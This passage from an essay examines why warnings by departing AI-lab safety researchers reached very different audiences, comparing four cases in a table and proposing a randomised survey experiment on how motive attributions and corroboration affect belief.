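| Jan Leike, May 2024 | 6 million | Altman and Brockman thanked him and agreed that safety work had to improve | One of the "doomers" who had lost a fight |
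| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | No well-known endorsement from senior staff | None; journalists mocked his letter |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million by 13 September | Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Amodei largely agreed | A "doomer" in an organised campaign |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Far fewer than Coxon's | A spokesperson listed security measures | None well known |

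According to paddo, who supplies the first three view counts, Coxon reached 28 times as many people as Leike because Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said. Hubinger's quick reply fits this explanation. But Leike's bosses had also partly agreed with him, and other people later confirmed a specific failing he named. Lambert's explanation seems at least as good. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and other news had left the public ready to be alarmed, and that even Coxon didn't expect his post to spread as it did.

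The table could mislead anyone who used it to measure the effect of an attribution. Coxon suffered the worst attacks and reached the most people, much more likely because fame attracted the attacks than because the attacks helped Coxon reach people.

Robinson's case shows that a warning can have little effect without anyone questioning the speaker's motives. He was well placed to judge how careful OpenAI was, and his comparison with nuclear power plants was concrete. Perhaps the public had heard enough warnings by October, or a complaint about how careful a company is grips people less than a claim that everyone might die.

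The one clear result of the 2024 exits was that OpenAI ended its non-disparagement clause. Vox had the documents, and their contents did not depend on Kokotajlo's beliefs about superintelligence.

### An experiment that could answer the question

Researchers could extend the simple test outlined earlier by also varying whether anyone corroborates the warning. They would do best to use a real warning that most people have forgotten, such as Leike's, because Coxon is so famous that many participants would already have an opinion of him. Researchers also wouldn't have to invent anything about Leike, since a true fact could support each of four attributions. He had been in a long dispute with his bosses (grievance), his ally Sutskever had lost a fight for control (factional), he had held a fellowship at Nick Bostrom's institute (ideological), and he joined a competitor the same month (career).

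Each participant would read Leike's statement with one of these facts, chosen at random, or with none. A third of the participants would read nothing more, a third would learn that a current employee had confirmed the shortage of computing power, and a third would learn that another former employee had. Comparing the last two groups would show whether it matters to people that the colleague stayed.

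Everyone would then answer four questions:

1. Did Leike believe what he wrote?
2. Did OpenAI give his team much less computing power than it had promised?
3. Was OpenAI careless about safety?
4. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe?

The second question is the most useful because we have good evidence about the answer. If a true remark about Leike's fellowship made people less likely to believe in a shortage that several sources have confirmed, it would have made them less accurate. A drop on the fourth question would be harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer.

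An experiment with five versions of the attribution and three of the corroboration would have 15 groups. If an attribution lowered belief from 45% to 40% and corroboration cancelled the whole drop, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the cancellation. That makes 46,500 people in all, fewer than Anthropic questioned in its survey. If corroboration cancelled only half the drop, researchers would need about four times as many people in each group.

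The experimenters could save money by asking the same questions before participants read anything. If answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, they would need 64% fewer participants. But some people don't like to contradict an answer they gave five minutes earlier, which would make every effect look smaller.

Half of those who had read an attribution would see it again before a follow-up survey a month later, much as people on X kept seeing the word "doomer" throughout September. If belief in the researchers recovered only among those who had not seen it again, critics would have to keep repeating an attribution for it to stay effective.
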